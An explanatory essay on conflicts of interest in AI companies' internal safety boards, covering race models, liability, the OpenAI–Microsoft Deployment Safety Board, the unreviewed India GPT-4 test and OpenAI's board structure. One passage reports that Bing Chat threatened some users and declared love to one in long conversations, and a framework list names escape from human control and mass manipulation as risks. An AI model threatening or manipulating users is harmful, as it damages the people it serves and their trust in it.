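# Conflicts of Interest in AI Companies' Own Safety Boards

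## Safety bodies inside AI companies and the conflict they face

An internal safety body is any board, committee, trust or panel that an AI company creates to review the safety or ethics of its own systems. Several of the largest developers have had one. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, before release. Such bodies are a form of self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules.

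Safety bodies inside AI companies have a conflict of interest because the people who judge a risk, or those who control them, gain from one particular answer. The company earns money from a release, and it usually also chooses the people who might delay that release, decides what they see, and can overrule them. This matters even if everyone is honest, since a sincere reviewer may have got the job because the chief executive found her views reasonable. Critics conclude that such bodies cannot do what companies set them up to do. Defenders reply that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to catch problems early, and that better design would remove much of the difficulty.

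### Where a safety body can sit

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors. The directors set strategy, oversee risk, and hire and fire the chief executive, who runs the company day to day with other executives. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, which in practice mostly means its shareholders' interest. Authority passes from shareholders to directors to executives to staff, but the engineers who tested a model know the most about it. Executives hear a shorter version of what the engineers know, and part-time directors hear an even shorter one.

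Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, insist on board seats to limit their risk, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). They also receive preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack, and as a group they often hold most of the votes. In one court case cited in the paper, a single venture firm ended up with 60% of a startup and the founder with 3%. Investors who control a board can replace senior managers, set their pay and steer major decisions such as a sale of the company. So people whose money depends on an AI startup's growth often have the final say over who runs it, and an internal safety body has to work within that arrangement.

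The lowest place a company can put a safety body is inside management, as a group of employees or executives who review a model before launch. Such a group is well informed because its members can directly ask the people who ran the tests. It also has the least protection, because the chief executive can change its membership or dissolve it, and its members' careers depend on the people whose launch they may delay.

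A committee of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), sits above the chief executive. The SSC can delay a model's release over safety concerns. A committee like this can draw on the legal authority of the whole board, so management has to take its instructions seriously. But directors meet only occasionally, get most of their information from management, and keep their seats only as long as whoever elects them wants them there.

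A company can also change who elects its directors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board later controlled its commercial arm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects some of the company's directors. These arrangements can influence a company more deeply than any committee because they determine who holds power. But they are poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch, since replacing a director is slow and drastic.

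Finally, some companies appoint advisory panels of outsiders, such as academics, lawyers and campaigners. Google, Meta and the police-equipment maker Axon have all tried versions of this. Panel members have other jobs, so they can speak or resign in public without losing their livelihood. But they see only what the company shows them, and the company can usually ignore their advice unless a contract prevents it.

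Some AI companies have gone further and become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This legal form protects directors who want to delay a release, though it does not provide any safety review. In an ordinary company, a shareholder might accuse a director who gives up some profit for a public purpose of neglecting her duty. In a public benefit corporation, pursuing the stated purpose is part of that duty. The form does much less to restrain directors who want to go ahead, because they decide how much weight the purpose gets and shareholders normally still elect them. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. Members of the public cannot sue on that ground, even if they fear the company's next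 model or have been harmed by its last one.

The name of a body therefore says little about its independence. Five questions say more:

- Who appoints its members? People tend to pick reviewers who already see the risk as they do, and need not ask for any favour afterwards.
- Who can remove them? A member whom the chief executive can dismiss has to think about how many objections she can afford.
- What does the company tell it? A reviewer who sees only a summary from the launch team is judging the summary.
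- What can it stop? Powers range from writing a memo to blocking a release, and some bodies can block a release only until the directors overrule them.
- Who pays for it? Money covers salaries, but also staff and independent tests, without which a body cannot check what it hears.

A safety body needs both authority and information. It can do little with a right to block releases if it learns about them only after they are public, or with full access to test results if it can only advise.

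### Why the company gains from one answer

One reason to expect a tilt toward release is that the company receives the income from releasing early, while much of the possible harm falls on other people. Competition also makes waiting more expensive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, sets out most of this argument. A company that arrives first can patent its advances or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch away, and buy up scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. The people harmed may have had no dealings with the company. For example, when courts use biased software to estimate the risk a defendant poses before trial, the harm falls on the defendant, who did not buy the software.

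Three pressures affect safety decisions inside an AI company. The first is speed, because testing delays sales. The second is market position, since customers who leave for a competitor's model may not come back. The third is public concern, which works partly against the other two. A company that people distrust may lose business or attract regulation, which gives it a reason to be careful and also a reason to announce a safety board. Outsiders can see that a board exists much more easily than they can see what it has stopped, so a weak board may reassure them about as well as a strong one.

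In a hypothetical case, a company can release a model now or in three months. Releasing now earns it $500 million more but carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, a risk that three more months of work would remove. The expected harm (probability times loss) is $1 billion, so waiting is better for society as a whole. But the company gains by waiting only if it would bear more than half of that $1 billion itself, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If a rival would also take $300 million of its business during the delay, waiting costs the company $800 million, and it gains only if it would bear more than 80% of the expected harm.

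| Invented case | What waiting costs the company | Expected harm | Share of the harm the company must bear before waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, 1% risk | $500 million | $1 billion | More than 50% |
| Rival takes $300 million, 1% risk | $800 million | $1 billion | More than 80% |
| No rival, 0.5% risk | $500 million | $500 million | None: at 100% it only breaks even |
| Rival takes $300 million, 0.5% risk | $800 million | $500 million | None |

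The $300 million is a real loss to the company, but for society it is only a transfer, so competition changes the company's calculation while leaving society's roughly the same, provided the rival's model is no more dangerous. The result also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe. If the company's own staff put the risk at 0.5% instead of 1%, waiting would no longer be worthwhile even for a company that would bear all the harm. Askell and colleagues judged in 2019 that the ability to measure the expected harm of a particular AI system was extremely limited, and there is no track record for checking estimates of a disaster that has never happened. An internal safety body therefore has to estimate the probability that its employer has most reason to want low.

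### The race model

The example assumes the rival's behavior stays fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes what happens when all the competitors adjust to one another.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster.

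A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can make up for a lack of skill by cutting corners on safety.

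Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team shaves a sliver, ε, off its safety level. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in those cases where it would have won anyway. With equal teams that happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Setting gain equal to cost gives

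s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that figure reaches 1.

Under the formula, adding teams also increases the danger. A team is hurt by its own recklessness only when it would have won anyway, which happens less often as the number of teams grows, while the advantage from reducing safety stays the same. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

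In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of other teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster, a result the paper calls surprising. If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, because if it took any more precautions, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own. A leader ahead by 0.1 therefore has a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. Under the paper's formulas, with μ and e again at 1, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible leads is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Teams with no information cannot tell when a race is close, so they never cut safety in response.

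There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the danger, because only weak teams gamble and they rarely win against many competitors. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer if everyone knows everything than if each knows only about itself.

The model relies on strong assumptions. There is one finish line, and the first team to cross it wins a transformative prize. Teams choose their precautions once and cannot react later, and every team feels the same enmity toward all the others. Askell and colleagues doubt the finish line in particular, and think that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also point out that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, in which case teams have much less reason to hurry.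 On the other hand, the model counts only the teams' own losses and still produces a race to the bottom. Harm to the public, which is central to the invented example, would add to those losses.

### Racing, restraint and what rivals can see

Newer models relax some of these assumptions, and their conclusions differ. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady, independent rate. If the better firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader holds back even though it cares only about profit. Firms therefore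 don't always have an incentive to rush. But this logic can restrain a firm only if it believes the risk is high, so much again depends on whoever inside the company estimates that risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model on the effect of information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, competitors could not respond to each other, so knowing about rivals could only tempt them to take more risk. When firms can respond, that knowledge also lets them check whether a rival is keeping a promise to go slowly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a formal study of races between states, finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically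 when they learn they are close. It concludes that public information is generally less risky than private information. For companies that release model after model, this seems more plausible than the 2013 result. An internal safety body, however, will often have no means of checking management's claim that a competitor is, say, three weeks from launch.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, and that one player's unsafe choice made the other's more likely. Players' measured taste for risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices after controlling for race position and the history of play. People in a simplified game differ greatly from a company with lawyers and a brand to protect, but the result suggests that choosing cautious people for a safety board may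 achieve less than one would hope if the company is behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies passing through a period of very rapid AI progress, each choosing how much computing power to put into research. It calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk before a company accepts the delay. This threshold is 0.25% under a common rule that binds every company, but 8.3% when each company races on its own account. About 7.5 percentage points of the higher figure come from competition for customers, 0.5 from the fact that each company counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience for income. The threshold rises with the number of competitors, from 5.0% with two companies to 10.6% with four, which agrees with the older model.

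These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario, assumes how fast the companies race, and then fits the strength of the contest to match that speed. The share that the contest explains also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Two results still bear directly on internal safety bodies. If every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies race harder in response, and risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. Even a perfectly independent board can restrain only its own company, and restraint by one company achieves much less than the same restraint by all, because its rivals slow down only partly.

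### When reputation, liability and customers close the gap

One objection is that companies do pay for the harm they cause. Customers avoid products that hurt them, bad news damages a brand, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. In the invented example, all of these raise the share of the harm that the company bears, and waiting becomes the more profitable choice once that share passes the threshold. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made drug companies bear most of the cost of their failures. They add that people at AI companies care about more than profit, so an analysis that assumes they seek only profit describes a kind of worst case.

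But the objection holds only under several conditions. Customers must be able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, either before they buy or from failures they observe afterwards. They must care about the difference, and the company must expect to deal with them long enough for their opinion to matter. The people harmed must also be able to penalize the company, through the market or in court. The first condition is hard to meet with complex AI systems, because buyers cannot inspect a large model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Learning from failures is a poor substitute when the first one might be catastrophic.

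Research on older industries shows that the reputational penalty a company faces for causing harm depends on who is harmed. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss can be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covers 73 incidents at power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 and finds no significant market reaction overall. The paper's explanation is that markets punish a firm only when it harms its own customers or suppliers.

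Accounting fraud differs in that its victims are the investors themselves. According to *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, the loss of reputation in such cases is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Reputation evidently punishes a company severely when the people it harms do business with it and can go elsewhere, but a stranger living downwind of a refinery has no such business to withdraw. None of these studies covers AI companies, and a widely hated chatbot maker might fare worse than an oil firm. But if the pattern holds, a developer will lose a lot of money when its model gives paying customers bad answers, and roughly the legal penalty when its model helps a criminal attack a hospital.

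Liability is also limited because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the company in the invented example is worth $40 billion and is fully liable for the $100 billion disaster. It would go bankrupt after paying 40% of the bill. With a 1% chance of disaster, its expected loss is $400 million, still less than the $500 million it gains by releasing now. Insurance helps only if an insurer can cover a loss of that size, and Askell and colleagues doubt that this would always be possible. They also mention harms too diffuse to attribute to any single company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online.

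So the reply is strongest for faults that show up soon, affect paying customers, have an obvious culprit and cause damage the company can pay for. A safety reviewer and the sales department want much the same thing for such faults. The reply is weakest for rare, very large harms to people who are not customers, where the internal safety body may be the only part of the company with a reason to ask for the three months.

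## The joint Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft

The DSB was unusual among internal safety bodies because two companies shared it. OpenAI builds models, and Microsoft, for years its largest investor, also had the right to sell them. If OpenAI alone had run a safety review, Microsoft could still have released a risky model. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI's own caution would matter little if it had to hand its models over, because Microsoft would decide whether an unsafe system reached users. The post also complained that neither company had explained how much access Microsoft had.

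### How the review worked

Microsoft (2023) described the board on 26 October 2023, in an update on its safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need thorough pre-release reviews well before any law required them. They had since used these processes for several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023.

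The two companies first defined capability thresholds together. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning use in a product such as a search engine. Staff then prepared a file for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and addressed the model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The file could include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Part of the DSB's job was to find out what the model could do.

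Microsoft then ran its own second review, which covered the finished product instead of the underlying model. A company can fix some problems in the product without changing the model. For example, a filter can stop a search engine from showing an abusive answer, but customers who get the same model by another route could still see one. Both companies were supposed to consider the model itself in the joint review.

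Microsoft added the chatbot Bing Chat to its search engine in February 2023. According to Microsoft, staff first tested the model with OpenAI, and a mixed team of experts then ran many rounds of tests on the product before a limited preview. They developed measures for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and for claims that its sources did not support. They also added content filters, links to sources and a cap on exchanges per conversation.

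Microsoft introduced that cap only after launch, when long conversations had led the chatbot to threaten some users and declare its love to one. Either testing had not revealed this behavior or Microsoft had not considered it a reason to delay the launch. Completing a review therefore did not ensure that the chatbot would behave well, although this behavior was far less serious than the disasters that frontier-model reviews are mainly meant to prevent.

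Microsoft's description of the DSB leaves out most of what readers need to judge the board's independence. It gives no names, no number of seats for each company and no voting rule, so it is unclear whether one company could block a release that the other wanted. It also doesn't include the thresholds or mention any penalty for going ahead without a review. In the same update, Microsoft did name the executives who chaired its own Responsible AI Council, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott.

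Secrecy about the details of a dangerous capability may be justified, since a published test can help people misuse a model. That argument seems weaker for the number of board members or a yearly count of approvals and refusals. Microsoft does publish similar figures for another internal process. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) states that the company's Sensitive Uses team, which reviews high-risk applications of AI, had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023.

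In its 2023 update, Microsoft supported government licensing of highly capable models, with close exchange of information between developers and regulators, and did not present the DSB as a substitute for law. Until such a licensing system existed, the DSB depended on both companies choosing to follow it.

### What each company stood to gain

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and roughly $2 billion more over the next few years. In January 2023, soon after the India test described below, it announced another investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft received a capped share of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm. It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's growth brought business to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power to train its next models.

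Microsoft also had a more immediate reason to hurry. Google dominated web search, and Microsoft saw OpenAI's technology as a chance to take some of that market. When it launched the new Bing in February 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. For Microsoft in late 2022, a three-month delay could plausibly have cost at least the $500 million of the earlier invented example, though nobody knew how many people would switch to Bing. (Few did.)

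The two companies were also competitors. According to Microsoft's later summary, their January 2023 agreement let each company independently commercialize any advanced technology that OpenAI developed. A business that wanted GPT-4 could buy it from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure.

A joint board has an advantage in such a relationship. If each company reviews models alone, the more careful one loses customers to the other, and its staff will hear that delay achieves nothing because the partner will release anyway. A shared rule removes that argument, as the common rule does in Gan's model. The DSB could in principle have provided such a rule for OpenAI and Microsoft, but not for Google or any other company.

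A shared rule works only if both companies follow it and each can tell when the other doesn't. The DSB also had no obvious member with an interest in blocking a release. Microsoft and OpenAI might catch each other's mistakes, and they might disagree about which of them should release a model first or through which product, but both earned money once it was out.

### The Bing test in India

In late 2022, before the public had heard of GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of it on some Bing users in India without prior review by the DSB.

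The public first learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an interview to the New York Times. He had left the company that spring and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, at the risk of losing his shares, so he had little to gain financially from speaking. He said that Microsoft ran the test without the DSB's approval, and that the DSB did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely. He was not under oath or cross-examined when he made these claims.

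Microsoft at first denied the account, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself, saying further investigation had shown that Bing ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand.

That correction is the best evidence that the episode happened, because Microsoft had reason to prefer its original denial. The denial may have been an honest mistake. If so, Microsoft's records were poor enough that, more than a year after the test, its spokesman could not readily find out which model the company had shown to the public. The correction does not confirm Kokotajlo's further claim that the DSB failed to act once it knew.

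In 2025, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal described events inside OpenAI in an excerpt from her book *The Optimist*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of her account, states that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had failed to tell the company's directors about the test. According to Hagey, they found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting. Windows Central reports that Altman attended the meeting but did not mention the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

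Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

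Her concession makes her more believable, since Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness and a more alarming account would have helped them more. It also leaves room to dispute how much the episode matters. A defender of Microsoft could argue that the lapse was only procedural and that a small test of a weak early model was a reasonable way to learn about its faults. By Microsoft's account, the DSB did eventually review GPT-4, and no one has shown that the test seriously harmed anybody.

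I think Campbell's answer is more convincing, but it needs the added premise that a company cannot know a model is low-risk until someone has examined it. Finding out what a model could do was part of the DSB's job. If product managers can skip a review whenever they expect it to find nothing, the board will review only the models that already worry them. After a late review, the board can still recommend withdrawing a model, but it cannot prevent any harm users have already suffered. Skipping reviews also becomes more dangerous over time, because a team that skipped one for a weak model has a precedent for skipping one for a strong model.

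The test also exposed a weakness in how the DSB detected breaches. The DSB apparently had no technical lock on the models, such as a system that blocked a model from running in a Microsoft product until the DSB had approved it. If Kokotajlo is right, the board learned of the breach from how the product behaved. Employees then happened to tell OpenAI's directors, and told the public a year and a half later.

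### The three GPT-4 enhancements

In the winter of 2022, around the time of the India test, OpenAI was considering three additions to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* calls them "somewhat controversial" and reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one. In Hagey's fuller version, Toner had asked for proof.

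There is much less evidence for this allegation than for the India test. It became public through a journalist's reconstruction more than two years after the event, and neither company has made an admission comparable to Microsoft's correction. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's counsel disputed the allegations. Toner had made a more general complaint on a podcast in 2024, saying that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for the directors' worries (Fortune, 2024).

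Even if the account is accurate, Altman may not have lied. He might have confused an approval in principle with a final one, assumed that approval of one feature covered a closely related one, or relied on a subordinate who was wrong. The explanation matters a great deal for judging Altman but little for judging the DSB, because in every case the directors got an incorrect picture of the DSB's decisions from the executive whose products it was reviewing.

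The way the directors learned of the DSB's decisions was therefore a weakness in itself. OpenAI's directors were legally responsible for the company and could have intervened if management ignored a safety objection, but only if they knew about the objection. If the DSB had sent a copy of each decision directly to the directors, which would have taken almost no effort, Toner would not have had to ask for documents.

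The story also contains the only public hint that the DSB sometimes withheld approval. Two features apparently lacked its approval when the chief executive was presenting them as cleared. The DSB may have refused them, which would count in its favor, or it may not have reached them yet. The record would therefore look the same even if the DSB never refused anything.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

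The third dispute concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before its directors dismissed Altman. By Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the DSB. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

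Murati was among the executives who shared doubts about Altman with directors before the dismissal, and the exchange was part of the material that reached them. The evidence rests on messages from the time, which makes it better than a recollection years later. Still, Hagey presented it in a book and a newspaper, where Altman's lawyers could not question Murati or the counsel before a judge. If Hagey reports the counsel's denial correctly, it contradicts what Altman told Murati, but it does not show whether Altman invented the advice, misunderstood a conversation or heard it from someone else in the department.

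It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the DSB's review. The model was cheaper than GPT-4, could take in much longer documents and knew about more recent events. One could reasonably call it a more efficient version of a model the DSB had already examined, or a new model, since a longer input allows new uses and a lower price lets more people try them. The companies' unpublished thresholds might not settle the question either, because a capability threshold is harder to apply to a series of small changes than to one large jump.

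Bing Chat had already raised a similar problem. According to *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, it did not run on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model which answers to prefer and which requests to refuse. Two systems called GPT-4 may therefore behave quite differently. A safety body has to decide whether its approval covers a named model, one exact version of it, or everything built on the model.

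If a chief executive can decide whether a new version needs review by reporting what the lawyers think, the DSB reviews only what management chooses to send it. A safer rule would have required the companies to notify the DSB of every new version and let the DSB decide which were minor enough to skip a full review. This would have taken some time, though it should not have taken much for a model that really was just a cheaper GPT-4.

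### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Campbell testified in a lawsuit about OpenAI's charitable mission, not about the DSB. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI, sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that they had abandoned that mission to enrich insiders. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted an unspecified amount of money for the work of OpenAI's charitable arm.

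Altman rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". He testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit company while he expected to control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

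Safety came up in the case as evidence of whether OpenAI was following its mission. Piedmont Exedra reported that on one day jurors heard from Campbell, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and an expert on nonprofit governance, each of whom suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its purpose. The argument was roughly that OpenAI had promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, that keeping this promise meant following its own safety procedures, and that OpenAI and Microsoft sometimes failed to follow them.

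Musk's claims failed because he brought them too late. The time limit for suing usually starts when the plaintiff learned, or should have learned, of the wrong. A court that finds the limit has passed does not need to decide whether the wrong occurred, so the verdict did not settle whether the safety allegations against OpenAI and Microsoft were true. An appeal would first have to address the time limit, and winning it would only give Musk another chance to prove his case.

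The trial still improved the evidence, because witnesses spoke under oath and the other side could question them. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reported. That helps OpenAI against Musk, who had presented himself as the champion of safety. It does not help much with the India test, since a company can be more careful than a competitor and still break its own rules.

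The India test is the best established of the three episodes. It took place, and Microsoft has admitted the most important part. The reports about the disputed GPT-4 approvals and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute are credible and supported by some documents, but they describe private conversations, and no court has reached a conclusion about their accuracy.

### The board's later history

Microsoft wrote much less about the DSB after describing it in 2023. Its May 2024 transparency report never mentions the joint board. The report's section on how the company decides to release AI applications includes a box about the collaboration with OpenAI, but the box mentions only Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A timeline of Microsoft's work on responsible AI has the release of a software tool, the Responsible AI Dashboard, as its entry for 2021 and omits the DSB, whose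 processes date from the same year.

The 2024 report describes a review inside Microsoft. Teams test their product, then senior experts examine the results and can add requirements before launch. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that its pre-release reviews covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which the company sells OpenAI's models to businesses.

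That report gives an example of Microsoft testing an OpenAI model. In 2024 Microsoft wanted to give its assistant, Copilot, a voice using GPT-4o's audio abilities. Its Sensitive Uses team arranged for internal and external testers to attack both the bare model and the finished product. One danger was that the system might imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a mechanism that blocked any output too different from the voices on offer. The work seems to have been careful, and it shows that a buyer can catch faults in a supplier's model. Microsoft could use the results to delay Copilot, but they gave it no evident power to stop OpenAI from selling GPT-4o elsewhere.

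OpenAI was building its own structures at the same time. An update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) describes the SSC and a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, Microsoft set out thresholds of its own. They cover five dangerous capabilities:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
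- help with destructive cyberattacks
- expert-level work without supervision, including AI research
- escape from human control
- manipulation of people on a large scale

Microsoft first runs general tests of reasoning, planning and programming on its most advanced models, as an early warning. A model that does well enough then gets a deeper assessment, which rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical. Models rated high or critical need further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, which is a stronger public commitment than any in its 2023 description of the DSB.

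The framework covers OpenAI's models less clearly. It applies to another company's model if Microsoft trains the model further using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged would not meet this test, but the framework might still cover it, because Microsoft also assesses any model that falls under frontier-AI laws such as those of the EU, California and New York.

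Microsoft has continued to revise its internal process. Its website describes a central oversight process that checks whether teams have dealt with risks before a release. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reported in September that the company had reorganized its Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) also announced an alliance with 18 universities to test the company's systems from outside. These changes may well improve Microsoft's own reviews, but they do not replace a decision that also binds OpenAI.

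The commercial partnership has loosened too. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, or roughly ten times what it had invested. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032.

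Under the October announcement, if OpenAI declares that it has built artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Some of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's decision. The announcement did not give the panel a role in reviewing releases, and it did not mention the DSB.

These documents do not establish whether the DSB still exists. The companies may have kept it without writing about it, merged its work into their separate reviews, or let it lapse. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the joint process to evolve, which fits all three possibilities. The growth of separate reviews makes a smaller role more likely than a larger one, but that is a guess. If the DSB no longer exists, the partners have lost a check that could in principle stop a model at both companies, and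 neither has told the public why.

### The five questions

- **Who appoints it?** Presumably Microsoft and OpenAI, since it was their joint body. Microsoft's description mentions no outside members and no public way of choosing them.
- **Who can remove its members?** The description gives no terms of office and no protection against dismissal. If the members were employees or executives, as seems likely, their employers could replace them.
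- **What is it told?** It received detailed files from the companies' own staff, which is better access than most outsiders get. But it could not count on hearing about every test, as the events in India showed, and the row over GPT-4 Turbo suggests that management might decide whether a model came before it at all.
- **What can it stop?** On paper a model above the thresholds needed its review before release. In practice Microsoft went ahead without one at least once, and no penalty is on record. Whether the DSB ever blocked a release that either company wanted remains unknown.
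- **Who pays for it?** The two companies supplied the staff and the testing, and both made money from the models under review. Microsoft's description mentions no separate budget.

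## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

The OpenAI directors who could not get a reliable account of the DSB's decisions formally had the strongest internal check in the industry. They ran a charity that controlled the company, had no duty to put investors first, and could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Five days after they signed the decision, he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

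### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners and could not sell shares. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company whose investors and employees could earn a limited return. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

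Capping investors' returns at a hundred times their money does little to discourage haste, because until they reach the cap they gain from extra profit much as they would in an ordinary company. The cap mainly determined who would get the wealth if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, and any restraint on risky releases had to come from the people in control.

The nonprofit's directors governed OpenAI LP, whose first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of the organization's aims. Investors and employees agreed in writing that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested billions but got no board seat, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out.

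A majority of directors could also add or remove board members. According to *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from the week of the crisis, this left the board answerable only to itself. Investors could not vote the directors out, but no outside group, such as members or shareholders, could confirm the directors' authority in a dispute.

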